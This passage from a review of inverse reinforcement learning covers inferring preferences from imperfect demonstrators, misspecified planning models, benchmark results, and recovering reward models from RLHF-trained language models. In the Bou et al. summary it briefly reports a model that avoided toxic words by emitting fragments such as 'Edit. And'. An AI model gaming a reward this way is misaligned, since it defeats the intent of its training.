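A person might spend 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99% of the days. A model with the right goal and a perfect account of the plan would reach 100%, but small mistakes about the plan could easily bring it below 99%. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong preference. The longer the plan, the smaller the share of days on which the two models disagree. The error matters as soon as a shortcut to the goal appears,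 because the first model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

One objection is that the right model should make finer predictions, such as how a student studies as well as whether they do. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but an accurate theory of the mechanism does not always predict best. They give the example of language modelling, where simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

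They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last day. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and the algorithm has to infer how much she values finishing. One version assumes that she plans optimally apart from Boltzmann noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work, it attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it was before the first day. Another version allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about finishing. An analyst using the first version would therefore have a precise but wrong estimate after day six, and would have learned almost nothing about how much she values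 finishing by the end of day nine.

In these cases, better data or a richer model could at least reveal the error. Steinhardt and Evans regard addiction as harder. In their example, Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of hypothetical situations. Yet most people would not want a machine that assists Bob to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Accurate prediction does not settle which of his choices are evidence of what he values. One proposal is to predict what people would choose after long reflection or expert advice, but this still assumes that such choices are closer to their values.

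A high score on held-out behaviour can therefore refute the prediction reading and leave the wrong-reward reading untouched.

### When a wrong model does no harm

In practice, analysts know something about how people plan, and their models are partly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025), a doctoral thesis that draws on several papers written with Alessandro Abate, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inferences become faulty. A wrong model is harmless if it still leads to a reward equivalent to the demonstrator's. This requires that, for any reward R the demonstrator has, the assumed model can produce the demonstrator's policy and produces it only from rewards equivalent to R.

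In maximum-entropy IRL, assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. A demonstrator with reward R and noise level σ = 2 behaves exactly like one with reward R/2 and σ = 1, so an analyst who wrongly assumes σ = 1 infers rewards half their true size.

If the analyst only needs to identify the best action in the original environment, much larger departures from the Boltzmann model are harmless. In the version of the model that Bayesian IRL uses, the inferred Q values rank the actions in each state by how often the demonstrator takes them. As long as the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other in every state, that action is also best under the inferred reward, even if the frequencies don't fit the Boltzmann formula at all. A careless expert meets this condition, but the two-step planner doesn't, because they nearly always choose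 the café when the restaurant is better.

A wrong discount factor fails the test if the reward can take any form, however small the error. Suppose a driver's discount factor is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.95. Add to the driver's reward a shaping term built with 0.9, so that the driver's behaviour does not change and the analyst infers the same reward as before. For an optimiser that uses 0.95, the added term equals

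[0.95 E[h(s′)] − h(s)] − 0.05 E[h(s′)]

The bracketed part is harmless shaping. The rest penalizes reaching states where h is high, and because h can be arbitrarily large, this penalty can change which action is best. The driver's two possible rewards now call for different policies, but the analyst gives the same answer for both, so that answer is wrong for at least one. Using the driver's own 0.9 afterwards does not solve this, because the analyst's model cannot distinguish rewards that differ by shaping built with 0.95, and those rewards call for different policies under 0.9. The same argument applies to a demonstrator with false beliefs about where actions lead, because E[h(s′)] depends on those beliefs.

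People may not have a constant discount factor. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives, and walking itself carries no penalty. From one step away, a café worth 4 comes to 2, and a restaurant worth 10 and three steps away comes to 2.5, so they set off for the restaurant. At the café door, the café is worth 4 and the restaurant, now two steps away, comes to about 3.3, so they go into the café. In a 2025 paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate concluded that the behaviour of such agents generally does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. This gives some support, for one specific and realistic kind of demonstrator, to the view that inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover the preferences of bounded agents, although the result concerns time preference rather than planning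 depth.

The argument about discount factors requires that the reward can be set independently for every state and action, so that h can take any form. An analyst who knows that only two destinations matter can go wrong in far fewer ways.

### Small model errors and reward errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of the demonstrator yields a nearly correct reward. They infer the reward's parameters θ by maximum likelihood and measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the demonstrator takes. The divergence is 0 if the model is exact, and 0.02 if the model predicts an even split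 between two options but the demonstrator takes one of them 60% of the time.

The negative result applies to any environment with continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset, assumed model and tolerance, however small, there is a demonstrator whose policy stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The dataset contains only that demonstrator's most likely actions, so the error does not depend on an unlikely sample.

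The proof constructs this demonstrator by raising the probability of actions in tiny intervals around those in the dataset, and only under the true reward. Suppose actions run from 0 to 1, and a demonstrator with θ near 0 generally prefers low actions but has a quirk: it strongly favours a tiny interval of actions right next to 1. The analyst observes an action of 1 and infers that θ is near 1. Because the interval is so narrow, the demonstrator's policy is almost identical overall to one without the quirk. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to match the actions the analyst happened to record.

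Their positive result requires two assumptions. One is that the data identify a unique θ, which excludes the shaping terms behind the discount-factor argument. The other is that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Under these assumptions

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the average covers the states that the demonstrator visits. The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data. At the true θ, the assumed model's average log-likelihood falls short of the highest possible value by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred θ is the peak of that log-likelihood, so the peak is higher than the value at the true θ by no more than this amount. A curve that bends downwards by at least c can only travel a limited distance from its peak before it has dropped that far.

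Strong concavity implies that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become attractive again. This is plausible for many choices, but Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best for θ between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also derive bounds on the divergence for two biases. It grows at most in proportion to the error in the demonstrator's beliefs about transitions, and at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, which is what they mean by myopia. The second bound is

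2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |β₁ − β₂| / ((1 − β₁)(1 − β₂))

With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, the bound is 1,200. It describes the form of the relationship but is too large to usefully limit the error in a case like this.

None of their results is about limited planning depth, but the general bound applies to it. Suppose the restaurant's value is the only unknown and the analyst has unlimited observations of the two-step planner. The person chooses the café on 99.3% of trips, whereas the full-planning model with the true value predicts 1.8%, a divergence of about 4. To explain the visits, the analyst infers that the restaurant is worth 1 instead of 10. This error of 9 is within the theorem's bound, but the bound is loose because c is at most 0.018 here, which allows an error of 21. A planning limit is a small misspecification only when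 the demonstrator rarely reaches states where the limit changes their choice.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three small gridworlds. The agent could walk to a goal worth 3 past lava that would trap it, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going astray. The analyst had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of going astray, and others had a discount factor that was too low. In both cases the reward error rose steadily with the divergence, and small divergences produced small errors. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the analyst had to infer the pad's location. Its simulated demonstrators misjudged their thrusters or had not finished training.

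In the human test, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a single policy to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then varied the analyst's model from near-optimal play to the imitation policy, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model approached that policy. Reassuringly, they saw no sign that a slightly wrong model produces a badly wrong reward. The test is weaker evidence of what an analyst could achieve in practice, because the improved models were mixtures that already contained the correct model, and each experiment had only one unknown number to infer.

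If failure means inferring the wrong reward, the two theorems make it a matter of degree. A small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but only if the demonstrator is adversarial or the reward has more freedom than the data can constrain. A large error in the model, as in the café example, can cause a large error in the reward without either condition.

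### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some people make mistakes because they have not yet found out what they like. For example, a film fan may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and a recommendation system that treats every choice as expert behaviour will infer the wrong preferences from the early ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an analyst who sees such a learner's actions but not the learner's rewards, and who updates an estimate of the learner's preferences at every step.

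The first result assumes only that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that the average reward it loses per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. The analyst can then also approach the optimal average reward by assigning all the reward to the learner's most recent action and acting on that guess. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the analyst loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does.

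An analyst cannot always recover the rewards by watching a no-regret learner. A learner that takes the same action at every step has no regret if only that action has any value, but also if all the actions are equally good. Any estimate must therefore be far from the truth in at least one of these cases, however long the analyst watches. The problem arises because the learner is competent, as it does with any demonstrator who never errs.

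Learners who keep making Boltzmann errors are more informative. Such a learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimated values that converge to the true ones. The analyst counts how often the learner has taken each action, takes the logarithm of each count, and multiplies it by σ. If the learner's accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the analyst's average error also shrinks towards zero. Later choices gradually outweigh the early mistakes, so the analyst does not need to know how the person learns, but does need to know σ and the sum of the rewards. The guarantee weakens when some actions are very rare. In environments with several states, the guarantee covers the action values Q rather than the reward, so the estimates still include the value of the states each action leads to.

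Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their Boltzmann learner is not a model of bounded rationality, since it must eventually estimate every value perfectly. The two-step planner's estimates never converge unless the planner tries the restaurant and remembers it. The result shows that inference can still succeed when the demonstrator's mistakes are temporary, but it does not cover demonstrators whose planning is permanently limited.

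### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need a behavioural model. For each demonstrator, the analyst declares a number ε, an upper limit on how much reward that person loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within their declared limit. Each condition is linear, so standard optimisation software can find the set of remaining reward functions. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the true reward function stays in the set as long as the declared limits are correct.

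Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how badly the truly optimal policy could score under any reward that the demonstrations do not rule out. The first depends on how close some mixture of the demonstrators comes to optimal behaviour. The second can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator has a nearly exact declared limit and behaves in a way that rules that reward out. People with different weaknesses can therefore jointly reveal what none of them reveals alone. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which the guarantee for their own method becomes as tight as desired, while maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error.

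The experiments used 20 random maps, each a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that the optimal policy takes into account. Demonstrators planned well but ignored any portal they did not know about. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The scores measure how far the optimal policy falls short under the inferred reward, so lower is better.

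| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | Shortfall with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each person knew one portal, maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved with more data, because nearly everyone did the wrong thing at any given portal and the algorithm treated the majority's behavior as informative. A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made incorrect calls to the others. The feasible-set method ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy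 IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These results support the wrong-reward reading for maximum-entropy IRL and count against the impossibility reading, since another method recovered a good reward from the same imperfect behaviour. The demonstrators lacked knowledge rather than foresight, but the theory does not depend on why someone falls short. It replaces a model of the person's planning with one number, a limit on how far they fall short, which the analyst must supply. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. At the café, the two-step planner loses 4 per trip. A limit of 4 keeps both the true reward and the swapped one. A limit of 3 discards the true reward and keeps the swapped one, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the café visits.

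## Tests on artificial demonstrators with a known reward

Researchers can check an inferred reward only if they know the true one, and the easiest way to know it is to write it themselves. They program a reward into a simulator, train an agent to maximise it, and record what the agent does. They then give the IRL algorithm the recordings but not the reward. Rawat and Rust note that IRL research prioritises training agents from demonstrations, whereas economists prioritise predicting the effects of new policies. Most machine-learning benchmarks therefore measure how well the learned agent performs the original task, and few measure how close the inferred reward is to the true one.

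### Task scores in simulated control

The usual tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to run or hop. The true reward is mostly for moving forward. Harder tasks include steering a four-legged "ant" through a maze and turning a pen with a simulated robot hand.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, introduced a method called PIRO and compared it with a dozen others on nine such tasks. Adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL are often unstable to train. PIRO limits how far the reward can move at each step. It first improves the policy for a few rounds under the current reward, then changes the reward to maximise

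(demonstrator's total reward − current policy's total reward) − μ × (size of the change in the reward)

If the reward changes by much more than a target amount, μ rises for the next step, and if it changes by much less, μ falls. In theory, PIRO never decreases the likelihood of the demonstrations if μ is large enough and the policy is exactly optimal at every step. This guarantee concerns only how well the reward fits the behaviour. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the theoretical value of μ is about 3.6 billion, which would hardly let the reward change. The practical algorithm therefore uses far smaller values, without the guarantee.

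Each method received one expert trajectory per task, except for the pen task, where it received ten. The table shows the average score over five runs as a percentage of the expert's score. ML-IRL (maximum-likelihood IRL) is an earlier method that also avoids adversarial training.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | AIRL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 28 | 17 | 17 | 91 | 101 |
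| Humanoid | 8 | 9 | 5 | 101 | 108 |
| Walker | 7 | 75 | 1 | 87 | 102 |
| Hopper | 28 | 97 | 0 | 91 | 93 |
| Half-cheetah | 2 | 11 | 18 | 97 | 103 |
| Ant maze, small | 25 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 72 |
| Ant maze, medium | 4 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 35 |
| Ant maze, large | 10 | 8 | 30 | 3 | 77 |
| Pen | 4 | −1 | −56 | −24 | 24 |

These percentages are rough because zero is an arbitrary point on each task's scale. Still, the best methods clearly match the expert at running and hopping after one demonstration, while no method comes close to the expert on the medium maze or the pen task.

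These results measure task performance, although Chen and colleagues describe them as reward recovery. Scores above 100% mean that the learned policy earned more true reward than the expert, so it did not copy the expert exactly, and the expert was not optimal.

Behaviour cloning did better than AIRL on six of the nine tasks, and on the pen task it did better than every reward-learning method except PIRO. Where IRL does better, part of its advantage comes from trying out actions in the simulator, which PIRO and most of the methods compared with it can do. A cloned policy that leaves the one recorded path has no data on how to get back. The table therefore does not isolate the benefit of inferring a reward.

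Tuning is another reason to treat the comparison with caution. Chen and colleagues kept the rival methods' published settings but standardised batch sizes and training steps, and they note that adversarial training is highly sensitive to such choices. They also varied three of PIRO's settings and found little effect within moderate ranges. AIRL's score of almost zero on the hopper, where GAIL reached 97%, looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method. In Fu and colleagues' test, which used a different simulated ant and more demonstrations, AIRL reached 81% of the demonstrator's score.

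### Correlation with the true reward

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared inferred rewards directly with true ones in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. Their method, LFIRL, never trains a policy on a provisional reward. It relies on the Boltzmann formula, under which any small change to an action that makes it more likely must also raise its Q. LFIRL uses a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into an expert-like action through many small corrections. The corrections point toward more likely actions, so LFIRL can use them to measure how Q varies between actions.

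The slopes determine Q in each state only up to an unknown number b(s), the same ambiguity as in potential shaping. To choose b, LFIRL assumes that states where the task has ended have zero value, and otherwise chooses values that keep the implied rewards small. It then computes the reward as Q(s, a) − βV(s′). When Chen and colleagues removed the step that chooses b, performance fell across the tasks. LFIRL's accuracy thus depends partly on assumptions that the demonstrations cannot confirm.

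The tests used three mazes, a simulated kitchen, the pen task and a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. For each of nine methods, the researchers calculated the correlation and rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards over the same sample of states and actions. These averaged 0.77 and 0.85 for LFIRL, 0.69 and 0.72 for ML-IRL, 0.66 and 0.74 for AIRL, and 0.47 and 0.54 for the weakest method. LFIRL's lowest correlation was 0.67, in the kitchen, where the inferred reward accounted for about 45% of the variation in the true one.

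These correlations are hard to translate into regret. Correlation ignores differences of scale and added constants, but unlike the EPIC distance, it counts harmless shaping as an error. It also covers only the sampled states, whereas optimising the reward may lead a policy to states where the reward is most wrong. On the pen task, AIRL's reward had a correlation of 0.75 with the true one, yet in the PIRO experiments AIRL's policy scored far below zero on a pen task. The set-ups differed, and poor policy training could explain the low score, so this is only weak evidence that a reward can correlate well with the true one and still produce a bad policy.

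Chen and colleagues also trained new policies on the inferred rewards in the mazes and the kitchen. LFIRL gave the best or nearly the best results in most settings, but its performance declined when it had only half or a quarter of the demonstrations. The new policies acted in the original environments, so these results also measure task performance rather than transfer.

### Transfer after the environment changes

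The disabled-ant experiment by Fu and colleagues is still a useful model because it compares the inferred reward with the true one after a change that makes the old policy useless. The policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 41% as high as the one trained on the true reward. The inferred reward was therefore a poor substitute, even though it depended only on the state, as the theorem requires.

Neither the PIRO nor the LFIRL paper repeats this test. Both reran AIRL in unaltered environments, and they share several authors, so their results are not independent checks on it. For PIRO, Chen and colleagues inferred a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, then added wind and tested a policy based on that reward. They report only example landings, most of which succeeded. Without scores for a policy trained on the true reward in the same wind, it is hard to know how much the errors in the inferred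 reward worsened performance.

Another test of PIRO used a 7 × 7 grid where the true reward was minus the distance to a target. The map of inferred rewards closely resembled the true map. This is direct evidence that PIRO recovered the reward, but the analyst had already ruled out rewards that depend on actions.

### Reconstructing the reward of a language model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first build a reward model, which scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model discourages it from changing too much. If σ is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result of training gives response y to prompt x the probability

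π_trained(y | x) ∝ π_original(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/σ)

Taking logarithms shows that

r(x, y) = σ log(π_trained(y | x) / π_original(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

This is a version of the log-policy reward, which usually includes the value of the next state by mistake. When a whole response counts as a single action, there is no next state, so the formula gives the true reward apart from the constants. In theory, this makes the reward unusually easy to recover from a trained language model.

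Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward for avoiding toxic language from two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They learned a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin, using a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation of the text.

In a toy version, the models completed sentences of the form "The [person or thing] is [adjective]". The inferred reward identified 90% of the non-toxic completions, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. Ignoring ties, this means it ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The inferred rewards classified 84% of real comments correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

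Part of this accuracy may come from how the researchers chose the examples. In the toy version, they took non-toxic outputs from the trained model and toxic outputs from the original one, so the selection already contained the distinction the algorithm had to find. On the real comments, each round of learning also compared toxic with non-toxic sentences. The larger model's rate of toxic responses fell only from 23.7% to 22.2% during RLHF, yet it yielded the more accurate reward.

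Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these versions classified text about equally well but assigned it very different values, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because it offers interpretations that might match different people's preferences, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what a particular model was trained to do.

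*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a distribution over rewards, as Bayesian IRL does. It compares pairs of responses, one from the trained model and one from the original. The inferred reward was higher for the trained model's response in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for the largest model, with 8 billion. These figures measure how well the inferred reward predicts behaviour, not how often it favours the less toxic response, because the trained model's response is not always the less toxic one.

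Agreement with toxicity labels was better. The larger model's reward ranked a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one 92% of the time, and the smaller model's did so 83% of the time. For helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity, the figure was 70% for both models.

Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. The distribution was much narrower after five rounds than after one, but accuracy on pairs was almost unchanged, at 76% after the first round and 75% after the fifth. A distribution can narrow without becoming more accurate, as the example of the observer outside the café shows. The extra rounds still made the reward safer to optimise, which accuracy on pairs would not have revealed. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards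 from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

The remaining uncertainty about the reward helped identify altered prompts. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, and the spread of the reward distribution distinguished these from the others in 86–88% of pairwise comparisons. A standard toxicity score did little better than chance.

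Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by giving extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward ranked wrongly or almost equally. They report that the resulting rewards were closer to the true reward than standard IRL's, and that training on them reduced toxicity nearly as much as training on the true reward. They also prove that requiring a wider margin on the difficult pairs shrinks the set of possible rewards. But multiplying a reward by a large enough number satisfies any margin on pairs it already ranks correctly, so apart from ties, the requirement removes only scaled-down copies of rewards that remain in the set. The improvement in the experiments must therefore come from how the algorithm chooses among the remaining rewards.

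Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the closest reconstruction in *IR³*. They trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models. For each prompt, they gave a separate network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and the network learned to score the responses so that it could pick out the trained model's. The best scores for this task equal the logarithm of the probability ratio in the formula above, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The network can therefore learn the reward from samples, without calculating the probability of any response.

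The inferred rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true reward and agreed with it on 84–88% of preferences between pairs of responses. The top 10% of responses under each reward overlapped by about 91%, which matters because an optimiser pushes towards the highest-scoring responses. Beigi and colleagues then retrained the original model on the inferred rewards and compared this with simpler approaches.

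| Training method | Average true reward | Share of the original improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.15 | 0% |
| Imitation of the trained model's responses | 3.78 | 68% |
| Inferred reward | 4.41 | 94% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 99% |
| True reward | 4.55 | 100% |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model to favour the trained model's responses over the original model's, without building a separate reward. It did slightly better than IRL, so reproducing the behaviour did not require an explicit reward. An explicit reward is useful because an analyst can inspect it. Beigi and colleagues used theirs to look for features, such as padding, that raise a response's score without making the response better. They accept that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and aim for one that explains the change in behaviour rather than the exact reward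 used in training.

### Why success here says little about people

These demonstrators suit the algorithms unusually well. The Boltzmann form is the exact solution of the RLHF objective, so a successfully trained language model fits the assumed behavioural model by design. In control tasks, the expert is usually trained until its remaining mistakes are small. Nothing in these benchmarks resembles a person who makes the same mistake every day because they never look past the next junction. Language-model tests that treat the whole response as one action cannot involve planning depth.

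The analysts could also sample the original model as often as they liked and attribute every difference in the trained model to the reward. Nobody can make that comparison for a person, because there is no copy of a commuter, for example, from before they came to dislike traffic. Beigi and colleagues found that their rank correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79 when they reduced the data from 50,000 pairs of responses to 5,000, which is still far more than most studies could collect from one person.

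Joselowitz and colleagues included some faulty demonstrators, models whose RLHF had gone badly. For the smaller model, the inferred reward classified only 50% of comments correctly, no better than guessing. Training on that reward raised the rate of toxic responses to 16.5%, from 12.4% before any reinforcement learning. The algorithm had no way to tell the intended goal from the failure to achieve it. However, failed training differs from short-sightedness, and it may leave less trace of the goal in the model's behaviour.

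AIRL stayed below 20% of the expert's score on the five running and hopping tasks, although the experts were close to optimal. So if it did equally badly with recordings of people, their limited foresight would not be the obvious explanation.

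## Simulations with built-in limits and biases

Experimenters can test whether a demonstrator's limits cause IRL's errors by giving a simulated demonstrator a known defect and comparing IRL's results with those from a demonstrator that plans fully.

### Learning how the demonstrator plans

An analyst who doesn't know what is wrong with a demonstrator's planning might try to learn it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on random 14 × 14 grids. Each grid had walls and seven squares with positive or negative rewards, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator planned optimally. Five others each had a systematic bias:

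- The naive hyperbolic discounter overvalues immediate rewards and does not expect to be tempted, so it stops at a small reward on its way to a large one.
- The sophisticated hyperbolic discounter has the same weakness but expects it, and takes a longer route to avoid passing the small reward.
- The overconfident demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping and walks too close to penalties.
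- The underconfident demonstrator overestimates that chance and makes long detours.
- The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead, so it goes to nearby rewards and never considers a better one further away.

Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise, which made twelve demonstrators in total.

To learn the biases, Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates planning. Ordinary value iteration starts with a value of zero everywhere and applies the equation for Q repeatedly, and each pass accounts for one more future step. On a grid, a square's new value depends only on its neighbours, so the network can compute it with the same small weighted sum at every square. The weights replace the transition probabilities, and training can change them. After training on the overconfident demonstrator, for example, the weights might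 give slips too little importance.

The network is differentiable, meaning an algorithm can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted actions. If the analyst knows the rewards, the algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's actions match the demonstrator's, so the network learns how the demonstrator plans. If the analyst already has a trained planner, the algorithm keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards instead.

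Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both from behaviour alone, so the analyst needs extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid. They call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. They then compare two algorithms:

- Algorithm 1 assumes that the analyst knows the rewards on some grids. It learns the planner from 7,000 of these and infers the rewards on 1,000 others.
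- Algorithm 2 uses no known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, infers rewards with that network, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together on all 8,000 grids.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann demonstrator, then kept it fixed. They also tried an exact planner that assumed almost no noise. The table shows the true reward an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

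| Model of the demonstrator | Six demonstrators without noise (%) | Six with noise (%) | All twelve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned by Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned by Algorithm 2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

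On average, learning the planner gained 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator and about 20 over assuming an optimal one. But the gain over the optimal assumption came almost entirely from noisy demonstrators. Without noise, assuming optimal planning did as well as learning the planner, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases helps much less than replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurts. For the optimal demonstrator, the rewards inferred with the exact planner led to 98.1% of the maximum possible reward, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. One possible reason is that the network had only ten rounds of value iteration, while some routes across the 14 × 14 grid are longer than ten steps. The conclusion is fair for demonstrators without noise. With noise, both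 learning algorithms did far better than the exact planner, but the comparison did not include an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise, which would have been harder to beat. For the foreseeable future, Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

Another of their tests clearly shows that a method can predict behaviour well without recovering preferences. They removed Algorithm 2's initial training on an optimal planner, so that it learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch. An optimal planner using the inferred rewards then collected only 2.6% of the possible reward. This figure was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained almost no information the planner could use. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the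 same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62% for Algorithm 1, 64% for the full Algorithm 2 and 26% for the exact planner. All of these accuracy figures are lowered because several actions are often equally good. Even so, choosing a method by its predictions would have meant using nearly useless rewards and rejecting the method that inferred the best ones.

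### How much each defect cost

The results for individual demonstrators show how much reward an analyst lost by not modeling each bias. The figures are again percentages of the attainable reward. They can be compared only within a column, because one column uses the exact planner and the other uses the network.

| Demonstrator's bias | No noise, analyst assumes near-optimal planning | Noise, analyst assumes Boltzmann noise |
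|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 90.7 |
| Underconfidence | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Overconfidence | 97.5 | 84.1 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounting | 96.7 | 74.5 |
| Naive hyperbolic discounting | 96.1 | 77.3 |
| Short planning horizon | 87.5 | 90.8 |

Without noise, only the short planning horizon caused a large loss, about 11 points. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because a planner that knows where this square is can go there and stay. Most of the biases change the route more than the destination, but a demonstrator with a short horizon may never reach the best square. With noise, the short horizon caused no loss, while 13 to 16 points were lost to hyperbolic discounting.

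Ignoring noise was far worse than ignoring any of these biases. When the optimal demonstrator's choices became noisy, the exact planner's score fell from 98.1% to 8.7%. The network that assumed Boltzmann noise scored 90.7% with the same noisy demonstrator. Standard IRL's model of behaviour accounts for noise but not for a short horizon.

This ranking depends on how strong the experimenters made each defect. A shorter horizon would presumably have lowered the score more. The score is also a lenient measure of task performance, because a reward can be wrong about every square except the best and still score 100%.

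### Assuming the wrong amount of noise

Even when errors are purely random, the analyst has to decide how common they are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, describe this with a rationality level, 1/σ in the Boltzmann formula, which is higher when errors are rarer. Analysts often just set it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it from simulated demonstrations of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five new demonstrations.

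For Boltzmann demonstrators, this calibration led to regret about as low as knowing the true noise level. When the demonstrators were very noisy, regret was much lower than with the default. Assuming too little noise did much more harm than assuming too much. Suppose a driver takes a road whose value is 1 less than the alternative's. If the analyst assumes σ = 1, this choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward, so the true reward remains plausible. If the analyst assumes σ = 0.1, the probability is about 0.005%, and a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward. This problem doesn't arise with a driver who never makes mistakes, because the true reward then fits at least as well as any other at every assumed noise level.

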